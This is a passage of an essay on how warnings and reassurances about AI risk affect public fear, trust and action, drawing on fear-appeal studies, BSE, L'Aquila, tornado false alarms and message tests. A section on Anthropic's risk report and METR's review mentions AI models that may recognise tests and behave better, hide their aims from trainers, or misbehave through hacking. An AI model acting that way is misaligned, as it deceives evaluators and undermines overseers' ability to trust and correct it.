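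For driving, however, Carey and colleagues found little benefit when they combined 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. The messages frightened people a great deal (a correlation of 0.64, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.7) but had almost no effect on the driving measures (0.03, or a *d* of about 0.06). Most of the experiments measured how people said they would drive, and the rest used driving simulators or video tests, so the weak effect isn't mainly a matter of people intending to drive more carefully and then failing to do so.

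The contrast between the films' effects on fear and on driving is less clear than it looks. The figure for fear comes from four experiments with 619 people, and two of them didn't measure driving. So most of the evidence that the films frightened people comes from different experiments than the evidence that they didn't change driving. Still, the figure for driving is close to the one in Tannenbaum's larger collection, and a film may frighten its audience without achieving anything else.

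### Dangers that no individual can avert

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than smoking or speeding, since no one can prevent it alone. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes data from a test of 11 messages and exercises on 59,508 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports that a gloomy message made people more willing to share information about climate change, but didn't get them to do more of an effortful task that paid for tree planting.

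Sharing a post takes a second and passes the gloom on to somebody else. A campaign that measures its success in shares would conclude that the gloomy message had worked best. Coxon's 150 million views similarly measure how far the warning spread, but not what anyone did next.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried to make the future feel personal. They randomly assigned American parents to one of three texts about life in 2050. Some read a factual report, and others read a letter that AI had written in the voice of a stranger living then. The rest gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and received a letter written as if by that child as an adult. All three texts described one future with limited action on climate change and another with strong policies.

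The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but they didn't detectably increase support for a package of climate policies. Parents who read the letters were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. A letter from a parent's own child was no more effective than one from a stranger, and both kinds made the desirable future seem less likely.

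The researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. That left 659 people in the report group and 480 in the group with letters from their child, so more parents probably dropped out of the letter group. The parents left in each group may therefore have differed before they read anything. Because the letters mixed hope with dread, the trial tested emotional writing in general more than fear.

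Powdthavee and colleagues note that in the 63-country experiment, having people write a letter to a future generation was among the better ways to increase support for climate policy. Writing the argument oneself may matter more than reading a moving text, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

### Eight pages of doom

Hou and colleagues ran the closest test yet of a frightening message about AI, as part of their experiment on humanlike wording. The four main packets, each seven or eight pages long, covered either chatbots or the software that recommends films and products. When the researchers pooled the two subjects, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on 12 of 13 measures. They added a fifth packet, called Doomsday, to check whether any reading material could change people's views in one sitting. It contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic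 risks and other serious harms from AI.

Hou and colleagues recruited 97 readers online in the United States between January and May 2026, before the summer's incidents and Coxon's post. The readers answered questions before and after reading. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less favourably and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe.

The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if the packet changed people's views than if it didn't. It was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. These figures don't measure how much people's views changed. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed views on the risk of losing control of AI.

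The packet clearly made readers gloomier, but it is unclear whether it persuaded them of the main argument for catastrophic risk. With only 97 readers, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. The researchers also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the same set at each stage. If the later questions about testing invited more doubt, confidence in testing would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

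These readers described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards, but the Bayes factor for this finding was only 2.7. The paper calls this strong evidence, although a few lines later it calls a factor of 2.9 weak. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that warnings make people think of AI as a person.

The experiment didn't measure fear or behaviour, and it ended when participants finished the questionnaire. The researchers compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers. A stronger study would compare this group with people who read something neutral, then ask both groups a month later whether they had done anything about AI.

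### What efficacy could mean for AI

Most fear appeals recommend something that protects the person who does it. The difficulty varies from one danger to the next.

| Danger | Recommended action | Could I do it? | Would it protect me? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | Stop smoking | Many people find it very hard | Yes, it lowers my risk substantially |
| Radon | Test the house and repair it if necessary | Yes, if I can afford the repairs | Yes |
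| Catastrophic AI risk | Ask a legislator to support a safety law | Yes, in a few minutes | Hardly at all by itself |

Smokers tend to doubt that they can quit, whereas people who worry about AI have reason to doubt that the action a campaign recommends would work. This is a problem for campaigners because the best evidence that efficacy statements help is for statements that the recommended action works.

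Suppose 10,000 phone calls would raise a bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. If every call counted equally, each would raise it by 0.0001 of a percentage point. A call may still be worth making, because it takes five minutes and the law would affect everyone. But telling people that their call could help a little if many others call too promises much less than telling them that a vaccine will protect them.

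The benefit also depends on whether the law would reduce the risk, which experts dispute. An outside inspection might catch a dangerous system, or miss one that behaves well whenever it is being inspected. A campaigner who knows that efficacy statements make fear appeals more effective will be tempted to hide this uncertainty and present the petition as a solution. That would falsely reassure people, and those who signed might feel that they had dealt with the problem.

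Offering people a private remedy has a similar drawback. Many environmental organisations encourage people to calculate their own carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that this feedback did not change their behaviour. The AI equivalent might be a quiz about one's chatbot use, which would be easy to take but would have almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

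What a campaigner can honestly describe is collective efficacy, the belief that enough people acting together could achieve something. A short text might read:

> You can't protect your family from this danger by yourself. Laws that require outside checks on AI companies might reduce it, though experts disagree about how much. In a September 2026 poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If you have a view, you can call your representative's office about it.

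The poll figure shows people that they wouldn't be acting alone, and the last sentence doesn't assume which side they are on. The text is also less rousing than a promise to save humanity. Nobody has tested whether wording like this leads to more phone calls, or whether reading "experts disagree" discourages people from calling. A trial could count calls, which would be a better measure than stated intentions.

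If readers of the Doomsday packet really lost confidence in safety testing, then a campaign that frightens people to win support for testing could also weaken the case for it. Writers shouldn't hide the real weaknesses of testing, but they could explain what better testing would involve and why today's tests fall short of it.

### Can alarm do harm?

Albarracín also told Medical Xpress that no data showed audiences to be worse off after a fear appeal. The meta-analysis supports this only in a narrow sense, because it counted people as worse off if their attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved away from the recommendation, and didn't assess distress as a harm. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation. An unpleasant evening may be worthwhile for someone who goes on to have a cancer test, but someone who can do nothing about the danger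 suffers the fear without any benefit.

How long the fear lasts matters too, and these experiments rarely followed people for more than a day. Taylor Lorenz's prediction that vague talk of doom would feed anxiety is plausible, but a good test would have to follow people for weeks or months, comparing those who had encountered the warnings with those who hadn't.

There is slightly more evidence for fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will make a difference. The letters from the future each described a good outcome, but they made one seem less likely. The voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction were hardly more inclined than others to treat the risk as a priority. Witte's theory would explain that as avoidance, but perhaps neither party offered them anything to vote for. Neither finding shows that people had given up. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about the future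 may also become more determined to change it.

Violence is the most serious harm that frightening messages might cause, and the hardest to study. In 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and people disputed whether talk of AI ending the world was to blame. Showing that it was would require knowing what the attacker had read and believed, and whether they would have attacked someone anyway. An attacker's own explanation would help, but people often use a public cause to justify something they already wanted to do.

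Warnings about AI have reached millions of people, nearly all of whom have attacked nobody, so a warning alone is not enough to make someone violent. Warnings could still contribute to violence in rare cases. If a message tipped one reader in 20 million towards violence, an experiment with a few hundred participants would not detect the effect, yet 100 million readers would include about five such people. An accurate warning might have this effect as easily as an exaggerated one, so a single attack isn't evidence that the warning was false or that nobody should have given it.

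Witte's theory suggests one way that frightening messages could lead to violence. A person who believes that everyone is about to die, and that voting, lobbying and protest are useless, may decide that only violence would work. This is speculation, and a person could reach the same conclusion without campaigners' influence. But the possibility gives campaigners a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to reject violence explicitly, avoid presenting named executives as murderers, and be specific about which lawful efforts might succeed.

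## What do false reassurance, false alarm and self-interest do to trust?

People who can't check a claim about AI have to judge the person or organization making it, and they remember how earlier assurances and warnings turned out. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, and called this the asymmetry principle. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news items about a nuclear power plant near their home and to rate how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated most of the bad news as lowering their trust a lot and most of the good news as raising it only a little. The only good news that mattered much was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

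Slovic thought that bad news stands out because it comes as definite events, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good management mostly means that nothing happens. People also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Distrust then persists because people avoid those they distrust and so never see evidence that might change their minds.

The principle has held up only in part. Slovic's students weighed serious misconduct against fairly routine good conduct, so the bad events may have been bigger. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the principle in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries and found that both the kind of news and people's prior trust in the industry mattered. When Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food in 2004, bad news again had more effect than good. But most British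 people already disliked the technology, and their existing views explained much of the difference. Bad news does the most damage where people already partly expect it. Someone who suspects that AI warnings are hype will therefore give a lot of weight to one failed prediction, as will someone who suspects AI companies of hiding things to one leaked memo.

### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. In 1989 the government banned human food containing the cattle organs most likely to carry it, and ministers kept telling people that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that people had probably caught a human form of the disease from cattle.

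The judge Lord Phillips led a public inquiry into the affair, which reported in October 2000. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, repeated its main findings in *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report* (2000). The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. But the government was so anxious to prevent "an alarmist over-reaction" that it ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in government statements about risk.

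The reassurance misled people mainly by leaving things out. Lord Phillips said that the public kept hearing that beef was safe, but not always that this depended on removing the potentially dangerous parts, The Independent reported. People also did not hear that some of them might have caught the disease before the ban. In 1990 a cat developed a similar illness, which suggested that BSE might spread between species in ways that scrapie, a related sheep disease, did not. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded with a statement about the safety of beef that did not address this worry. The inquiry thought the statement was likely to give false reassurance, according to The Telegraph.

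"Beef is safe" meant "beef is safe as long as slaughterhouses remove the infected parts". According to Brown's statement, the officials who had to enforce the removal had not heard about the possible risk to humans either. The campaign therefore kept the reason for the precaution from them.

The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* lists protecting beef exports among the government's motives, and the inquiry called the government's policy "sedation". The agriculture ministry was then responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Dorrell later said he had been wrong to say there was "no conceivable risk from beef", according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000). The disease had killed 80 young people by the time of the inquiry's report. The inquiry's lessons, as listed by The Health Foundation, include taking reasonable precautions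 and being open about a risk even when it seems unlikely to affect people.

The inquiry's finding that confidence collapsed is a judgement, not a measurement, so it can't show how much the campaign reduced trust or for how long. It is clear, though, that the scientists called the risk "remote" and the public was told there was none.

### L'Aquila

In the first months of 2009, small earthquakes repeatedly shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Gioacchino Giuliani, a laboratory technician who believed he could predict earthquakes from radon, had warned of a large one in the nearby town of Sulmona at the end of March. It didn't come, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection service, then sent leading scientists to a meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a phone call that investigators happened to record, he described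 the meeting to a regional official as a media operation to calm people down.

Shortly before the meeting began, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the small tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should have a glass of wine, he said yes and recommended a local red. The claim about energy was wrong. An international commission that the Italian government set up afterwards reported that a swarm of small earthquakes can make a large one many times more likely in the following days, although the chance usually remains low, often below 1%.

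An earthquake killed more than 300 people just after 3:30 a.m. on 6 April. There had been two tremors earlier that night, and many families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. The surgeon Vincenzo Vittorini, who lost his wife and daughter, said that the official reassurance had persuaded them to stay inside.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors argued that the seven had assessed the danger badly and reassured people who would otherwise have left their homes. News reports around the world said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, but the prosecutors had said that nobody could have predicted it. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014, holding that De Bernardinis was responsible for the reassurance, and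 cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

The acquittals mean that the scientists' discussion was not a crime. At the meeting, one of them said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. Residents would have been better off hearing this than the remark about wine. But none of the scientists corrected De Bernardinis in public, so residents never heard how the experts' view differed from his.

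In both cases officials gave false reassurance because they feared a false alarm. Anyone who thinks talk of AI extinction is exaggerated may be tempted to do the same, and can avoid this by saying how unlikely they think the harm is and what that judgement depends on.

### Openness has a price

To test what happens when health authorities resist the temptation to reassure, Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave people either vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or specific information, which was favourable in some versions and unfavourable in others (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

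People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to have it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance made people no more willing to be vaccinated than specific information did, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

The experiments measured trust soon after people read a text, so they can't show whether that trust would last through months of argument. Nobody has run equivalent experiments on AI. If the pattern carries over, a campaigner who admits that a figure is partly guesswork will collect fewer signatures, and a company that admits what its tests can't detect will win fewer customers. To make these admissions, each would have to value later trust more than immediate agreement.

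A survey of people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines gives weaker evidence in the same direction. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 265 of 763 such people said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of those 265, or about one in five of the whole sample, felt that key information was missing. People who already doubt a vaccine have reason to blame whoever recommended it, so their explanations may not be the real cause of their scepticism.

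### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States end without a tornado. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the effect should appear here, and researchers have looked for it in several ways.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) used records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for storm strength and other differences, they estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect is large, but they counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored warnings.

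Surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although they didn't seem to know that their counties had more. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the American Southeast and found no link between a county's false alarms and what people said they would do. The residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who believed warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less and said they were less likely to respond.

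On this evidence, false alarms probably reduce people's response to tornado warnings somewhat, but most people still pay attention to them even though three out of four are false. One reason may be that residents take a warning to mean that a tornado could form nearby, not that one will hit their street.

Stating the odds also helps. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Many false alarms made them follow the advice less. Adding the probability of frost led them to follow it more and make better decisions.

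Residents can see that some tornado warnings were right, but nobody would be alive to look back on a warning of human extinction from AI that came true. Even if the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, people would have about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of surviving thirty years, and by then they would probably remember three decades of warnings that all seemed false.

People already count past AI warnings as false alarms. Michael Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) opens with leading researchers warning of profound risks and demanding a halt, then reveals that it is describing March 2023. This suggests that the alarm has sounded before and nothing happened. Three and a half years without a disaster do count against anyone who said in 2023 that catastrophe was likely by 2026, but they don't refute the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause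 and gave no date for a disaster.

Warnings that include dates therefore need care. Many readers of Coxon's post will remember "the end of the decade" and forget that he wrote "could". If humanity has not died out by January 2031, campaigners who repeated the date will find it harder to win attention for the next warning, even if it is better founded.

There is some evidence that stating uncertainty early protects a speaker later. In an online experiment in December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. told 2,165 people about a hypothetical vaccine, some of them with a range around the figures for safety and effectiveness. The range did no harm at that stage. When people then learned that the results were worse than expected but still inside the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. The equivalent for a forecaster is to say beforehand which outcomes would be unsurprising.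 A dated warning might read:

> I think there is about a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. So I expect most of us to be here in 2036, but our survival won't show that the danger was imaginary. I also expect AI to be running most research at the leading companies by 2028, with nobody directing each step. If it isn't, I will lower my estimate.

The last two sentences matter most because they give people something to check while there is still time to change course. They also commit speakers to admitting it if they are wrong, which may be why few warnings include similar sentences.

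### "Low risk", with conditions

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

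These two judgements are compatible. A model can be safe because it can't do great harm, because it wouldn't try to, or because its safeguards would stop it. METR relied mainly on the first reason, which weakens as models become more capable. "The risk is low" therefore depends on a condition, much as "beef is safe" did.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe, hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, but judges that each one alone shows such misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't share a flaw. For example, if models can tell when they are being tested and behave better, that could undermine more than one of the four. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, saying that models may recognise tests more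 often than it believes.

Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so the overall risk depends heavily on the earlier claim. With invented numbers, for example, if the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%. If the chance of misalignment is actually 10%, the chance of both is 4%.

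A journalist could write "Outside experts agree AI risk is low" or "Outside experts find safety report inadequate", but each headline would leave out half of METR's assessment. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), includes both halves: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

Anyone relying on METR also needs to know the terms on which it worked. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but cut nothing from it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more of the company's private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential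 information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but readers must trust METR's account of what they can't see. METR made this easier by listing in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the danger from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it usefully attached to each review an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so that readers could follow its change of view.

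Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly audit such reports yet. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could show to be false, and that a model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. If she is right, an outside auditor's approval of a company's report gives less assurance than approval of its accounts.

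A company can also reassure people outside its formal reports. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration" and not on misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. Legislators who had read only the letter would have thought the problem was a faulty setting, an explanation that many lay people already favour.

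### Who gains from a warning?

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, agrees with Seymour that a warning of extinction can be sincere and still help to sell AI. His reasoning is that a technology able to wipe out civilisation sounds able to deal with your email. Ball goes further. He thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. On this view, even people who are frightened of AI are accepting the industry's account of itself.

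Some of Serazio's own evidence counts against the theory that danger sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency, so the companies evidently didn't think danger would appeal to ordinary customers. The theory is more plausible for investors, who might put money into a technology because it seems powerful enough to be dangerous. But investors also dislike regulation, which warnings of extinction invite.

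Amodei replied to Calvin's list with his own list of steps that he said had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological questions and support for a California safety law. He added that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every one of them. He is right, and this is a weakness in the critics' method, because a theory that can explain both a warning and a sacrifice as marketing is hard to test. A step that costs money is still better evidence of sincerity than a statement that costs little, but it doesn't show whether the company's view of the danger is correct.

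Some of the people who fund warnings about AI risk have also invested in AI companies. Over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on efforts to make elite institutions take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropy, then called Open Philanthropy, helped fund the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he worries that many advocates are too friendly with the companies to propose remedies that would hurt them.

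On the other side, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump back several super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These super PACs attack "doomers" for holding up progress and for promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has started his own super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. These groups have at least as much money at stake as the people they accuse.

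### Paying the messenger

Advocates have also begun to pay people the public already likes. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since last year, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced video makers to devote 60% of their output during the program to AI's effects on society.

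The organisations are open about this funding. ControlAI's founder described the strategy to the newspaper, and the institute advertises for applicants. But viewers who haven't seen the newspaper report or the advertisement know about the money only if the video mentions it. American consumer law requires people paid to recommend a product to say so clearly. Those rules are meant for commerce, and it is much less certain that they cover a video promoting an idea.

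Sponsored presenters don't always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, made the sponsored episode although he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and he has also interviewed critics of the industry on his own channel. Some of the funded videos discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave, and never mention extinction. But a sponsor can influence what an audience believes just by choosing the subject. Viewers who see six of their favourite presenters cover AI risk in one month may conclude that concern is spreading, when one organisation has paid for all six videos.

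A useful disclosure would include the sponsor's name and aim, whether the sponsor saw the script, and the presenter's own view. For example, a presenter could say in about ten seconds, "ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, paid for this video. It didn't see the script. I think extinction is unlikely, but I think you should hear the argument."

People trust a claim less when they know that someone with a stake in it paid for the research. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American physicians to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the government had, even when the methods were equally good. A campaign that discloses its funding should therefore expect to lose some trust, but hiding it risks a much larger loss if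 a journalist finds out.

### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Some researchers keep quiet about policy because they fear that people will stop believing their science. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,235 Americans, who each read one of six versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest only reported a scientific finding, and others described risks or called for action in general terms. The two strongest supported particular policies, one to limit carbon dioxide from coal power plants and the other to build more nuclear plants.

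The scientist's credibility was about the same in five of the six versions and fell only when he called for nuclear power. People's trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ between versions. So advocacy did not in itself reduce credibility, even when it named a policy, but the choice of policy could.

The result is encouraging for AI but limited, because people read only one post by a stranger who had nothing to gain from his advice. Many of the researchers who warn about AI own shares in AI companies or depend on donors who share their fears. By analogy, calling for outside inspections might reduce trust in an AI researcher a little, and calling for a worldwide ban might reduce it more, but this is a guess that no one has tested.

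### What a motive can tell you

Some arithmetic shows how far a motive should change a listener's mind. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A person with nothing to gain warns you about it. You believe that such a person would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the danger is real is now

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

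Then you learn that the speaker profits from the warning and would have given it 90% of the time whether or not it was true. Replacing 0.3 with 0.9 brings your estimate back to the original 10%, because the warning now gives you no reason to raise or lower it. Your estimate would fall below 10% only if you thought the speaker was more likely to give the warning if it was false.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If Anthropic would call its models low-risk whatever it had found, you learn nothing from the statement and have to look at the tests, the safeguards and the opinion of outsiders such as METR. Tobacco companies had a financial interest in denying that smoking caused lung cancer, and people were right to distrust them. That interest was a reason to seek independent evidence, but it took studies of smokers to show that the companies were wrong.

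A listener who ignores Hubinger because Anthropic sells AI would, to be consistent, also have to ignore sceptics with AI companies of their own, such as LeCun. The listener would still have to work out whether an AI system could hide its aims from the people who trained it.

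## May a campaign talk about jobs and children when its main worry is extinction?

It is hard to explain on a doorstep how an AI system could hide its aims. Some campaigners have concluded that most people will never listen long enough, and that a movement to regulate AI should begin with dangers people already recognise, such as losing a job or a child growing attached to a chatbot.

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI, makes the fullest case for this strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that legislators respond to public opinion mainly on issues that voters rank highly, while lobbyists and officials have more say over the rest. Voters rank AI low, as the polls showed, and years of well-publicised warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. The paper therefore recommends campaigning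 on more concrete concerns.

It still aims to reduce catastrophic risk along with other harms. In a footnote for readers in the AI safety community, it says "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggests that people moved by such warnings are unusual.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the failure. People avoid reminders of their own death, and according to terror management theory they respond to such reminders by clinging to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth. Few would guess that something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so a story in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic. People also engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and a parent can imagine a child in trouble more easily than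 an AI takeover, which no one has experienced.

The researchers accept that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. A meta-analysis of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of frightening message that backfired on average, which is a reason to doubt that people generally reject warnings about death.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a harder case for the theory because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach's group replies that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI catastrophe might also start to work once people have a real event to compare them with.

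### Choosing the best and the worst

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. It had written three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

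Suppose someone sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices tell us how the person ranks five of the six possible pairs, because jobs ranks above the other three messages, and children and weapons both rank above extinction. A later question may show how the person ranks children against weapons.

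A simple way to score a message is to subtract the share of times people picked it as worst from the share of times they picked it as best. The figures below are invented, for an example in which 100 people each saw the same four messages once.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| Weapons | 10 | 20 | −10 |
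| Extinction | 25 | 50 | −25 |

Every best pick comes with a worst pick, so the scores add up to zero. A message can therefore finish last without being weak, if the others on the list are stronger. In this example, extinction finishes last even though a quarter of people found it the most compelling message. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might care more about that quarter than about the average score.

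In the real test, messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the summary on *From catastrophic to concrete*, a page by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, repeats the phrase. But in the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

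The result for weapons complicates the paper's argument. An AI-assisted attack that kills millions is a catastrophic AI risk, and few Americans have personal experience of weapons that could do this, yet messages about weapons beat those about inequality and mental health. The researchers suggest that news about war helped. People may also find misuse easier to imagine than loss of control, as the Quinnipiac poll and the German ratings suggested.

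Each theme had only three messages, so one message can also change a theme's score. The mental health theme did badly largely because of this message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. The extinction theme might likewise have done better or worse with three different messages.

### From a preferred message to an action

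Trippenbach and colleagues present their test as a guide to what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. But participants only compared sentences on a screen, and nobody checked whether they understood the danger any better. In focus groups, the researchers noticed that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

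A trial on another subject found that messages can improve people's attitudes without changing what they do. For *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned about 3,500 British adults to read one of five texts defending protest rights or an unrelated text. All five improved attitudes, and three made people more willing to act. Only the text explaining that protest works changed what people did. It raised the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points. A different text, about corporate power, improved attitudes most.

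Social Change Lab also ran a trial on AI in March 2026, with 3,467 British adults. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These results support Seismic's view of extinction but not its enthusiasm for messages about jobs. Seismic's test had no environmental theme, so it could not have identified the harm that scored highest here.

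More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a preference between sentences. But the essay's figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show that people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. Its other figures need checking too. It says Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach's group, citing the same Seismic survey among others, describes concern as steady at around 60%.

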